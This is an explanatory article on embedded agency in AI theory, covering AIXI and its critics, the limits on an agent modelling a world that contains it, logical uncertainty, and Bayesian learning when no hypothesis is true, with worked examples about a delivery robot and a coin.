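# Embedded agency: how agents model a world far larger than themselves

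## What it means for an agent to be part of the world it models

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it tries to understand and change. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Every known agent is embedded, but much of the mathematics of rational choice describes an idealised "dualistic" agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. An embedded agent and all its beliefs must fit inside a small part of the world those beliefs describe, a limit on size that a dualistic agent does not have.

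Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows what any series of presses would do in each one. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter him.

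Emmy is a hypothetical robot inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no separate function that takes her actions as inputs and returns outcomes. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, so it is hard to say what "choosing the best input" means for her. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one hypothesis about it in full detail. Because she is made of the same matter as her surroundings, she can study herself, rebuild herself or break.

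### AIXI, the theory of the outside agent

For Alexei there is an exact theory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 under the name AIXI, as an account of how an agent with unlimited computation should act in an environment it does not know. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line, which in slightly condensed notation is

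$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent and environment take turns for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a won game and 0 at all other times. The symbol $x_k$ stands for the observation and reward together, and the subscript $1{:}m$ marks the series from cycle 1 to cycle $m$.

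The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that the environment might be, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. This preference for shorter programs is a form of Occam's razor. When the real environment returns something a program did not predict, that program drops out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination.

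The term in brackets is the reward still to come. In front of it, sums and maxima alternate until the end of the agent's life. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum picks the best action in reply, much as a chess player considers moves and replies. With four possible actions and ten possible responses per cycle, looking ten cycles ahead means considering about $10^{16}$ branches. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

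*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and that its major drawback is that no computer can compute it. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that some program could produce a series of guesses that eventually comes close to the right answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable, partly because it is so hard to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. A version that only has to come within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. Scaled-down approximations do run, and one learned Pacman, tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

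Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI achieves rationality by being far bigger than the environment it learns about. They don't mind that nobody can run it, since they are happy to learn from such models. AIXI's size comes from the last sum, which ranges over every program, so the agent has to consider every computable world in full and work out all its consequences. These worlds are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that when two AIXI agents meet, each lies outside the other's hypothesis space (the set of possible worlds that a learner can consider), so the usual guarantee that a learner's predictions will become accurate no longer holds.

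The outside position comes in with the actions. They enter $U$ as free inputs that nothing in the environment computes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put it in terms of the policy, the rule that takes an agent from what it has observed to what it does: AIXI takes its policy to be fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. In the image of MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, AIXI's world has a slot into which the agent fits. (Hutter does call AIXI "embedded" in its environment, but he means that it exchanges actions and observations with it, which is the very arrangement Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic.)

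### Four complications

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent differs from this picture:

- It has no fixed input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and change itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world.

"Embedded Agency" warns against treating the difficulties of being an embedded agent as separate problems. An agent can rebuild itself only because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would leave it without well-defined input and output channels. For example, if Emmy, the paper's embedded agent, is a robot, and another robot of the same model runs the same code and has had the same experiences, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or both.

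The survey sorts the open research into four problems. One is decision theory, the problem of how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is a fact about the world. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five earns more. Now consider the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If this sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, whenever we can prove this about a sentence, the sentence has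 a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the five. People don't seem to make this mistake, and Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody yet understands how people reason instead.

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how the world will change, including in response to its actions. Embedded world-models is the problem of representing a world that does not fit inside the agent. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or turns into one, and wants its goals to survive. Subsystem alignment concerns whether the parts of a single agent serve the agent's goals. For example, an agent may want money as a means to some larger end, but a component that pursues only money may propose plans that wreck that end.

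The sections that follow take up the smallness of the agent, and self-reference where it bears on that.

### Moving the agent inside

The most thorough early attempt to repair AIXI's picture came from Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Their worry was practical. An agent that does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or its computer may take large risks with both. They moved the agent inside in two steps. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite them, though a separate and possibly infinite machine still does the agent's thinking. A space-time-embedded agent loses that machine too, and the environment itself computes it. The best such agent is

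$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, at most $l$ bits long. Actions and observations no longer appear. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates the formulation as a sequence of agents, in which the environment computes each agent from the ones before it with probability $\rho$. The function $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial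 patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and given enough cells, such a patch may need to learn about its surroundings and avoid incoming patterns.

Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has a single maximum, at the front, over initial programs. After that the world runs and nobody chooses anything. Orseau and Ring accept this, and write that genuine choice belongs to whatever process wrote the first program, for instance the programmers. Demski and Garrabrant object that, although the agent is now small and mortal, the definition of its intelligence still needs a super-intelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to put in. Orseau and Ring do remark that the programmers are part of the environment too, but no programmer inside the universe could calculate $V$, which takes in the universe's whole future. They also say that their framework circumvents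 the problem of self-reference because it selects the agent with the highest score, and that agent deals with self-reference to whatever extent raises its score. This works as a definition, but it doesn't help an agent reason about itself.

Others thought the framework specified too little to be useful. Hibbard points out that it offers no way to calculate $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring concede that they lack insight into it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. But it also reports that when a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment, its reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever.

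Later variants have made more progress on self-reference than on the size of the world. One of them, reflective AIXI, gives its programs access to an imaginary device that answers questions about programs using the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. The agents' hypothesis space then includes worlds that contain such agents. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but name the agent's unbounded computation as its serious limitation. Meulemans and colleagues go further and let agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so the agents have beliefs about universes that contain them. But their ideal agent begins by considering all computable universes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts with the environment, a computation that simulates the agent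 as part of what it does.

### The basic tools

Most work on small agents uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. A robot that takes parcels from the mail room of an office building to the third floor can illustrate all of these terms.

The state is everything about the building that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, which doors are open and whether the lift works. An action is a move or a button press. An observation is what the camera and microphone record. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) includes a figure captioned as a small agent interacting with a big external world. The agent in the figure keeps an internal state $z_t$, which need not match the state of the building. Its policy picks an action from this internal state, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, and the next observation updates the internal state.

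If the robot could see the whole state, its task would be a Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P$ of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function $r$. "Markov" means that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't change those probabilities. A robot that sees only the corridor in front of it faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which it receives observations that depend on the hidden state. Because history now matters, the robot needs a belief state, a summary of past observations that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. The classic belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025)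 explains that an agent that knows the transition and observation probabilities can always compute this list by Bayes' theorem, and can then treat the list as the state of an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the lift takes one minute when it works and six when it has stalled, because the robot has to restart it. A ramp always takes three. On an average day the lift has stalled with probability 0.2, so it takes two minutes on average and is the better choice. The robot listens to the lift while loading. In any given minute, a working lift hums with probability one half, and a stalled lift never hums. One silent minute raises the probability of a stall from 0.2 to one third, and a second raises it to one half. The lift now takes three and a half minutes on average, so the robot should use the ramp. For this delivery the belief state is a single number, the probability of a stall, and the robot's choice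 depends only on whether that number is above or below 0.4.

Exact belief states quickly become too large to manage, because a full belief about a world is much bigger than a description of it. If the robot also kept track of 40 doors, each open or shut, its list would need $2^{40}$ entries, about a trillion.

Regret is how far an agent's results fall short of the best achievable, which can be defined in several ways. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a learner with the optimal policy over the same stretch of time, and says that a learner has no regret if the expected gap grows more slowly than the time. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) compares a policy under partial observation with an agent that knows the state. After two silent minutes, a robot that knew the state would take the lift if it was working and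 the ramp if the lift had stalled, and would need two minutes on average. The real robot takes the ramp and needs three. Its regret by this measure is one minute, although no policy with the same evidence could do better. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this part of regret irreducible, since a more accurate representation of the same observations would not remove it. The paper also proves that not knowing the state need not cause regret. If the ramp took seven minutes, the lift would be the right choice whether or not it had stalled, so the robot would have zero regret despite being just as unsure.

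The last tools measure information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For other odds, the uncertainty, or entropy, is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each answer. The robot's uncertainty about the lift is 0.72 bits at the start and 1 bit after two silent minutes, so a true observation can make an agent less certain. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. One minute of listening gives the robot, on average, 0.17 bits about the lift.

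Bits can also measure the information an agent needs, stores and uses. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses entropy to count the bits an agent needs to identify what it is trying to learn, though it notes that a unit invented for communication systems may not be the right one for learning agents. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents an agent's limited capacity to store and compute as a ceiling on the entropy of its internal state. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) measures the bits a policy uses by the mutual information between its inputs and outputs.

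Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, prove bounds on how much regret an agent can avoid with a given amount of information. How much a bit helps also depends on the decision. After two silent minutes, a message from the building's server about the lift carries one bit and saves the robot a minute on average. If the ramp takes seven minutes, the message still carries one bit but saves no time, because the robot should take the lift either way.

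## Why an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains it

Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." To model its world in every detail, an agent would also have to model itself completely, and that self-model would be as big as the agent. The remark combines three obstacles: an agent has too little room to record the world, its predictions can change the thing they predict, and it may not have time to work out what its knowledge implies. These obstacles rest on different assumptions, so removing one can leave the others in place.

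### Too few states

Suppose a world consists of ten bits, three of which make up the agent. The world has $2^{10} = 1024$ possible states and the agent has $2^3 = 8$, so each agent state is compatible with 128 world states. An agent whose bits are 101 can conclude at most that the world is in one of the 128 states where those bits are 101. For an agent of $n$ bits in a world of $N$ bits, the number of compatible world states is $2^{N-n}$. Each bit added to the agent halves this number, but it reaches 1 only when the agent is the whole world.

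Better sensors or reasoning would not change this count. Leaving itself out of the model doesn't help the agent much either, because the seven bits outside it have 128 states, and its own eight states can sort those into at most eight groups, with 16 in each on average. An agent that made up half the world could in principle copy the other half, but no known agent comes close to that size. *The World Is Bigger!* simulates the agent inside its environment and derives a limit on the agent's capacity from that arrangement alone. The count assumes that the world could be in any of its 1,024 states, and the main objection to it concerns this assumption.

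Breuer (1995) proved a more general version in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showing that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system changes partly by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state, and that at least one such pair always exists. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that describe it) than the whole. In the ten-bit world, two states that differ only in a bit outside the agent make such a pair. Breuer's theorem concerns the present, so it is closer to the counting argument than to the paradoxes of self-prediction it is often mentioned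 with.

An agent may fail to record something even when it is small enough to fit. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study observers in a deterministic toy world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer is itself a set of particles, and some part of its state, perhaps only the positions, serves as its record. To measure an object, the observer needs a system in a "ready" state to write on. What it can learn depends on how much it knows beforehand about that system's state.

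Suppose the observer knows nothing about the page. It can still swap the states of the page and the object, and if its whole state serves as its record, it then has a perfect copy of the object's original state. But the swap overwrites the object, so a second measurement would not agree with the first. Gonda and colleagues therefore also consider repeatable measurements, which leave the object with the property they reveal. An observer that knows nothing about its page can learn nothing from a repeatable measurement. If it knows half, such as the positions on the page but not the momenta, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, even when its record is its entire state. Only an observer that knows the page completely can learn everything about the object, and no interaction in this world makes a poorly known page better known.

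The limit of one half resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though nothing in the toy world is quantum or random. This limit depends on the particular laws that Gonda and colleagues chose, so it may not apply in other worlds. An observer's size also limits what it can record. An observer that records only positions, but knows its page completely, can capture the full state of an object up to half its own size. The record doesn't have enough room for the full state of a larger object.

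### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose a mapmaker wants to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to build the road so that the map is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show that a map inside the territory can change the territory. Even with unlimited paper and a perfect understanding of the builders, the mapmaker could not draw a correct map.

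Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned this kind of trap into a theorem about anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Let $u$ be one complete history of the universe, from beginning to end. An inference device has a setup $X(u)$, which includes the question someone has put to it, and a conclusion $Y(u)$, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Both depend on $u$ because the device is part of the universe. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some quantity in that history, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for each value $\gamma$ that the quantity could take, there is a setup $x$ such that

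$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big].$$

In other words, someone can set the device up to answer "will it be 20 degrees?" and be certain that the answer will be correct, and can do the same for every other temperature. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the same test to observation. An agent that claims to observe something must be able to consider any question of this form and later answer it correctly.

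Wolpert proved that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer. The simplest example is the device's own conclusion. A device asked "Will your answer be no?" is wrong whether it answers yes or no.

Wolpert gives this question a physical form. At noon, a computer displays an answer to a question about the state of the universe at one o'clock. Let $H$ be the set of all one o'clock states that evolve, under the laws of physics, from possible noon states in which the display reads "yes". The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside $H$ at one o'clock. If the display reads "yes", the answer is wrong because the universe will be inside $H$. If it reads "no", the answer is also wrong because the universe will be outside $H$, since in classical mechanics two different states never evolve into the same one.

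The computer would still fail if it had more time, more power than any Turing machine, or a program that contained the correct answer. Wolpert says this refutes, in a limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future of a clockwork universe without error. The same reasoning applies to instruments that observe the present and to records of the past, because the definition of inference does not involve time.

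Two devices cannot infer each other either, if each can be set up independently of the other. Suppose two computers could each infer the other's answer. Then someone could set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first. No pair of answers satisfies both settings.

Wolpert points out that these results are worst cases. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible question. The theorem does not stop an astronomer from predicting an eclipse, because the moon does not react to the forecast. Wolpert also rejects an older claim that a forecast can never allow for its own effect on the person who hears it, and notes that engineers who design control systems routinely allow for such effects. If a forecast of heavy traffic sends some drivers elsewhere,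 the forecaster can look for a figure that will be right once drivers have heard it, but this fails when no such figure exists.

Competing agents often cannot make exact predictions of each other that stay correct once they act on them. If two players of rock-paper-scissors both want to win and can both predict each other better than chance, each player's prediction changes the move the other is trying to predict. Game theory resolves this by having each player choose each move with probability one third. The players can then hold accurate beliefs about each other, but only as probabilities. The reflective oracle, the imaginary device behind reflective AIXI, randomises for the same reason.

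Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, applies a similar argument to an observer's knowledge of its own present state. Aerts shows that even if an observer can perfectly detect some property of itself, it cannot perfectly detect the further property of being a perfect detector. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, because an observer that correctly reports "I am not observing perfectly" has made a perfect observation. A second observer could check the first, but it would face the same problem about itself. Aerts allows that real observers can be right with high probability about many things, but they cannot certify from the inside that they are right.

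The self-prediction results don't depend on the agent's size. A device that made up nine tenths of the universe would still have questions it could not answer. The results therefore rule out an infallible, all-purpose predictor, but they don't explain why an agent should model a forest as a few thousand trees rather than as atoms. It should do so because it lacks the room and time to model every atom.

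### Knowing the rules but not the outcome

A short program for computing pi contains, in a sense, everything there is to know about its digits. But nobody who has the program can say what the $10^{50}$th digit is, because no computer could finish the calculation. This uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about empirical facts, such as whether it is raining, and notes that people usually face a mixture of the two.

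Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme case in which an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe. It would have no doubt about which universe it was in but would still be unsure about nearly everything that happens there. The right world model would fit inside the agent, but the agent could work out the model's consequences only very roughly.

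Standard probability theory does not describe such an agent, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply. Ordinary learning depends on this assumption, which is called logical omniscience. To judge how much an observation supports a hypothesis, an agent has to know how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and it may not be able to work this out. An agent that lacks logical omniscience can also be exploited by someone who has calculated a little further, and who can offer it a series of bets that look fair to it but on which it is sure to lose.

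Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Any agent that runs on a computer must therefore hold some beliefs that are inconsistent with each other. *Logical Induction* proposes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before a proof is found.

Predicting the future by simulation is hardest when the simulated world contains the agent. Suppose a computer simulates the whole universe step by step, itself included, at twice the speed of the universe. One hour after the start, its memory holds the state of the universe at hour two. That state includes the computer's own memory at hour two, which holds the universe at hour four, including its memory of hour eight, and so on. The computer would therefore need to store an endless series of future states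 within the first hour. A finite memory could manage this only if those states repeated or followed from a shortcut. An astronomer can use a shortcut to calculate where a planet will be in a century without stepping through every day in between, but an agent cannot count on finding one for everything around it.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that a consistent algorithmic reasoner cannot compute how far ahead to trust its own forecasts in every chaotic environment, where tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. It would have to check, for every length of time and every starting state, whether its forecast stays close enough to what really happens. The paper only sketches the proof. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only a method that works for all such environments. Weather forecasters can still learn from their records how many days ahead to trust a forecast.

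### Can a part contain the whole after all?

In online discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, one critic argued that being inside a world does not prevent an agent from containing an exact model of it. On this view, the mistake lies in the words "and thus smaller", because a description of a world can be far shorter than the world itself. For example, the phrase "a trillion bits that alternate between 0 and 1" exactly describes a large world.

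The objection also applies to the agent itself. Two programs can behave identically even if one is much longer than the other. Suppose the agent runs the long version, and its code contains a short program for the entire world, in which the short version stands in for the agent. The agent then contains an exact model of a world that contains it. It would have to discover that the short version behaves as it does before it could use the model, but there is no contradiction in its containing one.

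It may still seem that a complete self-description must contain a description of that description, and so on forever. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes the same worry about self-reproduction: if a machine must contain a copy of itself in order to build another, it seems to need infinitely many copies. Programs called quines, which print their own source code, show that it does not. The following instruction is a quine in English:

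> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Consistent with this, an instruction can reproduce itself in full without containing endless nested copies of itself. One example is: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who obeys it will write out the whole instruction, including the quotation marks, because the words appear once as a command and once as the text the command works on. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique, called quining, in their problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills to let the agent's program and the universe's program refer to each other.

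So the claim that no agent can contain an exact description of its world is too strong. Meulemans and colleagues also support the critics. They describe ideal agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents themselves inside it, and whose predictions are certain to converge on the truth. However, these agents have unlimited computation, which real agents lack.

The objection works for worlds with a short description, but few possible worlds have one. In the ten-bit world, a three-bit agent can store eight different descriptions, so whatever code it uses, it can exactly describe at most eight of the 1,024 states, fewer than one in a hundred. If the world is regular, the agent can do well by choosing a code that describes the most likely states, but no code lets it describe every state the world could be in.

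The real universe is clearly not a random string of bits, and its laws may well be short. Suppose Emmy wants to know where each leaf lies on a lawn. If chance played any part in where the leaves fell, she cannot work out their positions from the laws alone and has to store them separately. Otherwise, a short program for the universe might determine every position and save her the storage, but she would have to run it from the beginning of time, and she does not have that long. A quine has a similar limit, since it reproduces the program's code but not the changing contents of its memory.

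An agent may therefore hold a compact and even exact description of a regular world, but it cannot record arbitrary detail about that world, or simulate all of it, including itself, faster than real time.

### How an agent can model itself roughly

Even if Emmy had the true program of the universe and a computer fast enough to run it, she would still have to find herself in the output. The output would describe atoms and fields, but she has only the picture from her camera to go on. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a world model that includes the learner as part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant credit the researcher Caspar Oesterheld with the observation that "mental stuff" and "physics stuff" are different types of thing, so the two do not fit together directly.

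One proposal divides the agent's knowledge into three parts. The agent knows some things about itself by introspection, such as that it is now seeing red. It has hypotheses about the universe, stated in physical terms. It also has a bridging hypothesis that connects the two, such as that it sees red whenever a certain wire in a robot carries a high voltage. If someone rewires the robot's camera, the agent can keep its physical hypotheses and change only the bridging one. AIXI doesn't need a bridging hypothesis, because its observations arrive through a fixed channel and don't come from any particular place in the world it models.

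Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that this is the right structure. It does not resemble how people imagine a baby learning. It also describes each possible universe as if from the outside and only then locates the agent in it, which is an odd way for an agent inside the universe to reason.

Any self-model can leave out most of the agent. Before visiting a new city, a driver may plan the route but not every footstep, and trust their future self to handle the rest. The plan represents that future self only as someone who can drive, read signs and walk.

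A rough self-model can also help an agent predict others. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions, so what they learn about themselves can be evidence about any agent built in a similar way. Suppose two copies of one AI system must each decide whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, so under the usual analysis, each should defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate. It only has to believe that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations, and it doesn't need access to the copy's code. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to act on such evidence.

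Including the agent in a model can make the model smaller. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things called world models. An environment model predicts observations from actions. An agent model predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts both actions and observations as a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. For each, they define the smallest model that makes the best possible predictions.

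The example has a hidden switch that is either on or off. One action, "reset", sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. The other, "hold", leaves it alone. After each action the agent gets a reading of the switch that is sometimes wrong. If one reading in ten is wrong, and the agent holds after a reset and sees only "on" readings, the probability that the switch is on is 0.9 after the first reading, about 0.988 after the second and about 0.9986 after the third. It keeps rising while the agent holds and the readings agree, but never reaches 1. Each of these probabilities is a different belief state and gives a slightly different prediction of the next reading. A model that has to be right for every possible series of actions therefore needs infinitely many states, although the environment has only two.

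When the switch is connected to a simple controller with three memory states, the controller resets, holds once, sometimes holds a second time, and then resets again. Long runs of holding never happen, so the joint model can leave them out and needs only five states. From the joint model, Baltieri and colleagues derive an environment model restricted to what the controller does. It has the same five states, plus a sixth for actions the controller never takes. They prove that an environment model restricted in this way needs at most one more state than the joint model.

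So an agent with settled habits can predict its own life exactly with a model far smaller than an exact model of its surroundings. The model is smaller because it omits the effects of actions the agent will never take, so it cannot predict those effects. If the designer wanted to know whether the controller should hold ten times before resetting, the six-state model would return only the mark for an action that never occurs. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's experience may likewise describe the agent and its environment together, and not how the environment would respond to something new. An agent needs some of the omitted detail to choose between its present habits and others.

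## How an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses is true

An agent that cannot hold an exact model of its world still has to learn about it. The standard theory of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a hypothesis space and gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, its degree of belief before it has seen anything. When evidence $e$ arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the new degree of belief:

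$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of the evidence if $h$ were true, and $P(e)$ is the average of $P(e \mid h)$ over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The update raises the probability of hypotheses for which $P(e \mid h)$ is above this average and lowers the probability of those for which it is below.

If a Bayesian learner initially gives a hypothesis zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. Proofs that Bayesian learners arrive at the truth therefore usually assume realizability, meaning that the true world is in the hypothesis space with a prior above zero. An embedded agent can rarely count on this, because it has room only for simplified hypotheses about most of its world, and these are nearly always false in some respect.

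### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A learner watches tosses of a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses: that the probability of heads is 1/3, and that it is 2/3. At the start, the learner thinks them equally likely. Heads is twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. Each doubling is one bit of evidence. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the odds in favour of 2/3 are $2^{H-T}$ to 1, so they depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

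With a fair coin, this lead is a random walk whose standard deviation after $n$ tosses is $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tosses the standard deviation is 10, and a lead of 10 either way makes the learner 1,024 to 1 sure of a false hypothesis. About 37 runs in 100 end with a lead at least that large. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 100, and a lead of 100 means odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1. But a random walk of this kind always returns to zero eventually, so the learner will keep switching between the two hypotheses forever.

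This learner's first forecast is its best. While the two hypotheses are equally likely, its probability of heads is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, which is 1/2, the correct value. One head raises it to 5/9, and when there have been 10 more heads than tails, it is almost 2/3.

Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would solve the problem. The tosses would favor it over each of the others by an average of 0.085 bits per toss, and the learner would settle on it within a few hundred tosses. But somebody has to know which hypothesis is missing and be able to supply it, and a weather forecaster can't add an exact model of the atmosphere to a list of models.

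### What the learner keeps and what it loses

One guarantee survives without realizability. Score a forecaster by charging it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $p$, so that confident mistakes cost the most. The learner's probability for the whole of the evidence is an average over its hypotheses, so it can't be smaller than any single term of that average:

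$$P(e) \;\ge\; P(h)\,P(e \mid h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log_2\frac{1}{P(e)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{P(e \mid h)} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(h)}$$

The learner's total charge therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/P(h))$, however long it forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and the learner's belief in each hypothesis to its trust in that expert. The learner trusts an expert more whenever that expert forecasts better than it does, so it ends up copying a consistently better expert before its total charge exceeds the expert's by more than this bound.

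For the coin, each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, so the learner's total loss can exceed that of its best hypothesis by at most one bit. In a run of 55 heads and 45 tails, the loss is 103.5 bits for the 2/3 hypothesis, 113.5 for the 1/3 hypothesis, and 104.5 for the learner. Always predicting a probability of 1/2 would give a loss of 100 bits. The guarantee only limits the learner's loss relative to its best hypothesis, which may be a poor one.

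The general case is the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's weighting of programs by length. A program of $\ell$ bits has a prior of $2^{-\ell}$, so the learner's forecasts are at most $\ell$ bits worse, in total over all time, than those of any predictor with an $\ell$-bit program. For example, they would be at most a million bits worse than those of a weather model a million bits long. If the forecasts were hourly, the learner could still lose about one bit per forecast over the first century, but the average loss must shrink towards zero after that. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the bound holds even if the world itself is not computable, since only the predictors used for comparison have to be. However, no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior.

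Besides good forecasts, an agent wants calibrated probabilities and accurate estimates of hidden variables, and it can fail to get either when none of its hypotheses is true. A learner is calibrated if the things it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The coin learner is poorly calibrated because it gives heads a probability of almost 2/3 during long stretches when heads comes up half the time. Estimates of hidden variables can also go wrong. For example, a doctor who considers only two illnesses may become nearly certain of one of them when the patient has a third.

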